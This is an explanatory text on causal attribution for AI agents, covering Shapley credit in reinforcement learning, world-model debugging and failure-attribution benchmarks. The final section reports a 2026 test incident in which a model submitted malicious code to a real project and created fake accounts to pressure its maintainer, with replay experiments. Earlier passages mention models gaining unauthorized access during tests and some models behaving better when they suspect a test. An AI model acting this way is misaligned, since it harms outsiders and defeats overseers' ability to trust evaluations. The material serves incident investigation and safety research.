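The split fails more seriously if an oil producer is large enough to move the world price. That violates the first condition, and subtracting the effect of the price then removes a consequence of the producer's own decisions. The search can make the same mistake if the agent rarely tried the actions that affect a variable, because the variable may then appear to be outside the agent's influence.

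The agent still has to observe the outside part of the state. Suppose pumping a barrel of oil costs $70. A small producer can't influence the price, but it should pump when the price is $100 and stop when it is $50. A program couldn't learn this if it removed the price from the state as well as the reward that the price predicts.

Finally, some luck depends on the agent's choices. A gambler can't influence a roulette wheel but can decide whether to bet. The winnings therefore aren't part of r_out, and their randomness remains in the reward the agent learns from.

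### Replaying an episode to separate skill from luck

Li and colleagues address this kind of luck by changing some of the agent's actions in a recorded episode and replaying it in a simulator. For a set of steps Z, they define

f(Z) = Y − Y_Z

Y is the total reward in the recorded episode. Y_Z is the reward when the simulator replaces the actions at the steps in Z with actions from a baseline policy. To divide the total between the steps, they use the Shapley value, the rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues used to divide an effect between an AI and a clinician. With T steps, the credit for step t is

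φₜ = Σ_Z [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] · [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)]

where the sum covers every set Z that leaves out step t, and |Z| is the number of steps in the set.

In SkillLuck, one of their test environments, the agent's first action takes it to a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the right final action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the luck branch, the agent earns 1 or 0 at random, whatever it does afterwards. Suppose there are only these two decisions and the baseline policy chooses at random. An agent takes the skill branch, chooses the right final action and earns 1. The table shows the average reward when the simulator replaces its actions.

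| Actions replaced | Average reward | f |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| First only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Final only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two steps, each difference in the formula has a weight of one half:

- The first action gets ½(0.25 − 0) + ½(0.5 − 0.5) = 0.125.
- The final action gets ½(0.5 − 0) + ½(0.5 − 0.25) = 0.375.

The credits add up to 0.5, the amount by which the agent beat the random policy. On the luck branch, the final action gets 0 because it never affects the reward. Choosing that branch gets 0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss. The method therefore still credits an agent in a single episode for a winning bet, and the luck cancels out only on average.

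Li and colleagues prove that training on these credits instead of the original rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. They also compared their learning method with ten others. In a 100-step version of SkillLuck, several of the others did as well or better without added noise in the rewards, but theirs did best with noise of standard deviation 3 at every step. In another test, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. Their method learned the right action in every run, while REINFORCE, a basic method of the kind described above, did so in about 58% of runs and the widely used PPO in about 5%.

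The replays also take computing time. In a third environment, the agent has to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting a smaller immediate reward. Only the new method, combined with a way of replaying important episodes more often, kept working beyond 10 choices. But it simulated 16 extra episodes for each real one, and used at least as much simulation in total as the other methods.

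The credits depend on the baseline policy, just as harm depends on the default action. In a small maze, an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. When the baseline was random behavior, all 13 steps received similar credit until the door was open, because a random agent would probably have failed at any of them. When the baseline was a policy that could already navigate but couldn't use keys or doors, the steps after the door received almost no credit.

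They also depend on which chance events stay the same in the replay. The simulator reuses a recorded outcome only while the state and action match the record, and otherwise draws a new one. Li and colleagues assume that these draws are independent. Their assumption doesn't restrict which environments an agent can learn in, but it affects attribution, as with the cup and the lorry. If the coin in the first example were not part of the state, the simulator would toss it again when the action changed. It could then report a difference of 99 or 101 points for an action worth 1.

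### Which of the simulator's errors caused a failure

An agent can also fail because the world differs from its world model, the simulator it trained in, which may be programmed or learned from data. A world model always contains errors, but most of them may be unrelated to a particular failure. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026), Li, Lee and colleagues adapt the Shapley method to find the errors that contributed to the failure.

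They start from the transfer gap, the difference between the agent's reward in a real episode and its expected reward in the world model:

gap = Y_real − E[Y_model]

The credit formula is the same as before, but Z is now a set of steps at which the world model determines what happens next. If the agent does much better when the model, instead of the real environment, determines what happens at step 536, then what actually happened at that step helped cause the failure.

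Testing every set of steps would be impossible in a long episode, so the method first treats each half of the episode as a single unit. It discards any half that gets almost no credit, divides the rest in two and repeats. An episode of 1,750 steps takes at most 11 rounds.

In one test, an agent playing the video game Pong scored the maximum of 21 with a working screen, but only 15 when the screen occasionally went black for a moment. The method traced the loss to two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311. The agent didn't lose its first point until about step 600, so someone looking only at the moment of failure would have missed the cause.

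For Pong episodes of 3,000 steps, the method needed 156 simulated replays. A version that considered every step separately needed about 4,200 for episodes of 300 steps and mostly failed on longer ones, even with 5,000 replays. In the platform game CoinRun, wind cut short 10 of the agent's jumps in a 1,000-step episode, but preventing two of those failures restored the full reward. In a simple gridworld, the method found up to five penalties hidden among a million steps.

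The researchers report that correcting the steps the method identified closed 100% of the gap in every test. In Pong, this figure results partly from how they scored it. They counted how many of the method's top-ranked steps they had to correct to restore the reward, then allowed the competing methods the same number of corrections. The gridworld is a fairer test because the researchers had chosen the penalized steps themselves.

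The search assumes that only a few steps matter and that their effects either all raise the reward or all lower it. If one blackout loses the agent a point and another, by luck, wins it a point, their credits can cancel when both fall in the same half of the episode. The method then discards that half without finding either blackout. Li and colleagues expect this to be rare because an agent trained to do well in the model usually loses reward when reality differs from it.

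They also used an unmodified game in place of a learned world model, and the same game with added faults in place of a real environment. This let them save the game at any step and replay it from there, which isn't possible with a real event such as a car crash.

The result also depends on the agent. A Pong player that remembered where the ball was heading might have returned it despite the blackout at step 536. The blackout was background change, but it led to a lost point only because this agent relied on seeing the ball at that moment. An engineer could therefore prevent the loss by improving either the world model or the agent.

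## Language-model agents in workplaces that others also change

A workplace language-model agent is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out through tools such as email, calendars, file storage and databases. Colleagues use the same tools, scheduled jobs run overnight, and other agents may be editing the same files. If a meeting has disappeared from the calendar by the next morning, the agent could have removed it, but so could a colleague, a scheduled job or another agent.

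A software agent leaves better evidence than a robot in a room. Investigators can use action logs, copies of the system from before and after, provenance records that tie each write to an actor, and replays. But any of these can lead them to blame the agent for someone else's change, or to miss an effect that appears after the agent has finished.

### Logs, snapshots, provenance and replay

An action log lists every tool call the agent made, with its time, arguments and response. It shows what the agent did, but not always what changed as a result. Suppose a colleague deletes a meeting at 2:01 and the agent, working from an older copy of the calendar, deletes it again at 2:03. Some systems report success even if the item is already gone, so someone reading the log would think the agent removed the meeting. The log can also omit damage the agent caused. If the agent renames a folder and the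 nightly backup then skips that folder because the backup looks for the old name, the log contains only a successful rename.

Someone also has to find the relevant part of the log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only when it assembled transcripts for an outside review in August.

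Comparing the system before and after the agent's work uses a starting-state baseline, so if a colleague enters a new customer during that time, the record appears among the differences. Delayed effects are also a problem for this method. Suppose the agent changes how long a database keeps old records from 90 days to 9, and the database deletes the older ones that night. A comparison made as soon as the agent finishes shows one changed setting and no missing records. A comparison made the next morning includes the deletion, but also any changes other people made that evening.

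Even the "before" measurement can be unreliable. In *Agent Step Value*, Zhang and Li (2026) scored steps in which an agent retrieved medical literature by how much better the agent's position was afterwards. Results from two evaluation channels disagreed on whether the step had helped or hurt in 48.3% of cases, while repeating the comparison through the same channel reversed the result in only 0.3%. They attribute the disagreement to one channel's use of generated text that already contained claims of support before the retrieval, which made the starting position look too good.

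Provenance records identify the actor behind each write and often include the previous value. They would separate the colleague's new customer from the agent's own changes. But the last actor to write something may not have decided what it contained. If the agent rewrites every line of a file while reformatting it, a line-by-line history will attribute a colleague's incorrect formula to the agent. If the agent enters a wrong exchange rate and a billing job uses it that night to produce 400 invoices, the record will attribute all 400 to the billing job. If the record also stored the data used for each write, an investigator could trace the invoices back to the exchange rate. That link would be missing if a colleague had read the rate on a screen and typed the result into another system.

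A replay restores an earlier copy of the system and runs the same period again without the agent, or with one of its actions changed. This comes closest to the but-for test if everything else stays the same. Suppose a scheduled job marks an order as late because a courier's website lists the parcel as delayed. By the time of the replay, the parcel has arrived, so the job doesn't mark the order. The mark appears only in the run with the agent, which wrongly suggests that the agent caused it. Outside services can also stop working altogether. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made weekly checks of remote servers that provide tools to agents, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over three months.

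An investigator can record a website's responses and reuse them when replaying events without one of the agent's actions, much as a simulation can reuse its random numbers. Reusing people's recorded actions in the same way can hide the agent's effects. Suppose the agent's email leads a colleague to cancel a booking the next day. If the replay removes the email but repeats the cancellation, the booking disappears in both versions and the email seems to have made no difference. To avoid this error, the investigator needs a model of what the colleague would have done without the email.

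Replaying only the agent's side is easier. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) freeze everything the agent has seen up to a decision and ask the model for its next action. In one case, an agent tries to switch from a chat with Mike to a chat with Mark. The switch fails, and although the screen still shows Mike's chat, the agent sends him a message containing Mark's password. Repeating that moment can show how consistently a model overlooks the screen, but not why the chat failed to change. The researchers list a technical glitch, interference by another person and the agent's own badly formed command as possible reasons, and in this case the command was the cause.

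### How AppWorld and Gaia2 decide which changes are the agent's

AppWorld, a benchmark that Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, leaves out other actors, so it doesn't have to separate their changes from the agent's. Agents carry out everyday tasks in nine simulated apps, including email, payments and shopping, which hold the data of about a hundred invented people. Tests written for each task compare the final database with the original to check that the required changes took place and that nothing else changed, apart from what the task allows. The designers call unwanted changes collateral damage.

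When no one else is acting, the starting state is a sound baseline. If a simulated colleague were added and made a payment during the task, the tests would count that payment as the agent's collateral damage. The tests would detect a setting that the agent wrongly changed, but the task ends before an overnight job could delete records because of that setting. When the benchmark was released, the strongest model, GPT-4o, solved about 49% of the normal tasks and 30% of the harder ones.

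Gaia2, which Meta released in 2025, lets the world change while the agent works. It runs on Meta's Agents Research Environments, a platform that simulates a phone with apps such as email, messaging and a calendar. Some events, such as a new email arriving, happen on a schedule whatever the agent does. Others, such as a friend's reply to a message from the agent, depend on what the agent does.

Gaia2's verifier checks the agent's write actions, the calls that change something, instead of comparing databases. It matches them with a list of correct writes that people prepared for the scenario, and checks their details, order and, where it matters, timing. The agent can make any number of reads, but an extra write makes it fail. If a scheduled event adds a calendar entry, that doesn't count against the agent, because the verifier checks only the agent's own calls.

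This method attributes changes using the action log, so it evaluates each call but not its consequences. An agent that sends the right message passes even if the recipient misunderstands it and cancels the wrong dinner. The method also needs a list of correct writes, which nobody has for ordinary work. In Meta's tests, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored highest, passing 42% of scenarios on the first attempt. Much stronger models have appeared since, so neither benchmark's early scores show what agents can do now.

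### When researchers change the environment on purpose

Researchers can measure how many failures a change in the environment accounts for by making only that change and keeping the task the same. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers start from a successful run, identify something it relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and remove it before a new run begins, without telling the agent.

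A changed task is kept only if the original solution now fails and an adapted one works. Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a harder set. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on the first set and from 88.8% to 79.7% on the harder one.

As with the Pong blackouts, either a different environment or a better agent could have prevented many of these failures. Telling the agents about the change recovered much of the lost performance. The figures don't show how often changes cause failures in real offices, because the researchers chose changes to break a working solution.

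Liu and colleagues modified the tools on 123 servers in ways that imitate real software updates, then gave agents the same tasks with the old and new versions. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Planning errors rose by 34.1% and reasoning errors by 35.6%. Someone who examined a single failed run might reasonably record only a planning error by the agent, because seeing the update's effect requires comparing the two versions.

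An agent can also do damage just by reading. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, notes that other recent tests of side effects focus on calls that change a system's state and treat unnecessary reads as wasted calls at most. But some reads have consequences. Opening a message can send a read receipt, and a laboratory test can use up the sample.

Zhang isolates this with a time-travel puzzle. A dance can go ahead only if a dragon head was on a van that left on Saturday, and there is a 70% chance that it was left behind. The agent can travel back and load it, but whatever the agent has already read must remain true. If it first looks at a photo and sees the head still in the hall, it can no longer load the head. Looking at the photo therefore lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%, although a comparison of databases would detect no change.

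Because the puzzles are small, a program can calculate exactly what each read costs:

regret = best chance of success before the read − best chance after choosing it

In the example, the regret is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 whether or not the photo shows the head in the hall, so the score reflects the agent's decision, not its luck. In puzzles of this type, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of episodes and succeeded in 67%, while the best policy would have succeeded in 91%. When a general reminder that reading can make some changes impossible was added under every record, harmful reads fell to 1%.

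### Naming the responsible agent and the decisive step

Many systems divide a task among several language-model agents, for example one that plans, one that browses the web and one that writes code. When the result is wrong, developers want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test whether a language model can work this out from the log. The dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labeling them, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

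The definition is a but-for test with a correct action as the default. Let Z be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run after correcting agent i's mistake at step t. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes qualify as decisive, the earliest is chosen. Which mistakes qualify depends on what happens after the correction. Suppose one agent fetches the wrong price list at step 3, another replaces it at step 5 and a third makes an arithmetic error at step 8. The 2025 definition adjusts later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means correcting step 3 also removes the arithmetic error, so step 3 counts as decisive even though the wrong list did no harm. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the rest of the run unfold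 from the correction. The arithmetic error then probably still happens, and step 8 is decisive. But under this approach, if two unrelated mistakes would each have ruined the result, neither is decisive, just as neither the match nor the lightning passed the but-for test.

In practice, nobody reruns the Who&When failures. The experts judged what would have happened, and so does the method of Liao and colleagues.

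In 2025, the best method for identifying which agent made the decisive error was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step where it happened was right 14.2% of the time. Giving GPT-4o the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent, but for the automatically generated systems it found the step less often than random guessing, which was right 19% of the time. The methods were more useful for finding general tendencies, and all of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors in one system.

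Results had improved considerably by late 2026. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for this task together with the software around it. They compared it with larger models on Who&When and two successors. The table gives the highest accuracy from either their comparison or Liao and colleagues'.

| Benchmark | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
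|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Who&When Pro | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| TraceElephant | 70.8% | 38.4% |

The figures in a row don't always come from the same method. The hand-built part of Who&When has only 58 failures, so Liao and colleagues' 3.45-point gain over the previous best step accuracy means identifying the correct step in two more failures. TraceElephant also provides the context each agent saw at each step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

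According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's creators produced their labels by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the case only if the run then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with a known error. The method provides better evidence of causation than an expert's opinion, but chance can still produce wrong labels. Suppose an agent would fail 20% of the time when resuming from the same step without the inserted error. If the error were harmless, the run would still fail 20% of the time, and the dataset would wrongly list the error as the cause of those failures. Some cases also have several acceptable answers, according to *DeFA* (2026).

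Inserted errors can also be too easy to recognize. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 Who&When Pro runs by an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the inserted error was the last step with written reasoning, because the resumed steps had none. A rule that always picks that step is therefore right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning says, while GPT-4.1 was right 58.8% of the time. Models trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

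Another benchmark includes both inserted and natural failures. A classifier given only one step at a time scored 65.7% on the inserted failures, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but it scored 20.0% on the natural ones, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. A high score on inserted failures is therefore weak evidence that a method could identify what went wrong in a real office.

### Whether "the environment" can be the answer

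Who&When attributes every failure to an agent and a step. When a web-browsing agent failed to find a fact, the labelers visited the websites to check whether the information was there. But the dataset is meant to record agents' mistakes, and it has no label for a failure caused by a missing page. An investigator who used the same format for every failure would have to blame an agent even when a website was at fault.

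Failures that the agent did not cause may be fairly common. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs on a benchmark of tool use and removed 12 because the agent's behavior had not caused the failure. A method that identified the right step in each of the remaining 88 would get a perfect score, but a company that used it on all 100 would wrongly blame the agent 12 times.

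Other researchers do allow failures to be attributed to the environment. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) has nine categories of failure, including the agent, the environment, the evaluator and the people who stand in for users. A reviewer can name a main cause and contributing ones, or leave a case contested, for example when two databases have conflicting records of whether a shipment took place. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) separates the type of failure from responsibility for it. A tool call may fail because the agent supplied a wrong argument or because an outside service was down. If the service returned a malformed response and the agent failed to check it, both contributed to the failure.

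*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before attributing a failure to the agent. One way is to run the same agent with a controlled change to its environment and see whether the failure still occurs. If the same code fails on one test machine and passes on another, the machine is the more likely cause.

The available records don't always show whether an agent or its environment caused a failure. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reviewed 50 unsuccessful runs on a web-browsing benchmark to see whether hidden infrastructure faults explained them. It found no such faults, and traced nine failures to problems with the interface or with reading the agent's output. The labels for another 37 were too coarse to support a firm classification, and the remaining four runs had too little recorded detail.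 Attributing all 50 failures to either the agent or the environment would have made the results simpler but less accurate.

### Replaying a security incident with added facts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a cybersecurity test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had run the test 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

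In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

The logs and the affected project left no doubt that Mythos 5 had carried out the attack, but they did not show why. Mythos 5 had described its targets as fictional characters in the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, giving the model better information should have prevented it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this with replays.

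Long tasks exceed a model's context, so the system periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary of the history up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the tools' responses, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

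After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the test's limits. But when it continued the task, the additions made no difference to how often it attacked, and with all 16 it attacked in every observed run. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

In the replays, the model attacked just as often when it had the missing information about the maintainer, which is good evidence that the lack of that information did not cause the attack. The replays also indicate that a clear prohibition would usually have stopped the model at that point, so the lack of one passes the but-for test in most of them. Whether a tester should have to forbid attacks on strangers, however, is a question about norms.

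Adding a fact to a summary may not change what the model takes to be true while it works, and Mythos 5 sometimes kept treating the maintainer as simulated despite the additions. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, because the model's invalid arguments always favored the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human developers use such assistants too. The replays are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers describe their evidence that the behavior originated in training as indirect. Testing that origin would require a version of the model trained differently.

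The replays also don't reproduce the original run, because the model made new random choices, worked from an edited summary and received invented responses. They therefore show how Mythos 5 tends to behave in similar situations, not exactly what it would have done that day. A model may also behave differently if it realizes the responses are invented. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation.

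To see whether the behavior was more general, the researchers ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the models may behave better when they suspect a test.

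When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Comparing the outside project before and after the run would show no change in either case, so it would not distinguish a model that chose not to attack from one that was unable to.
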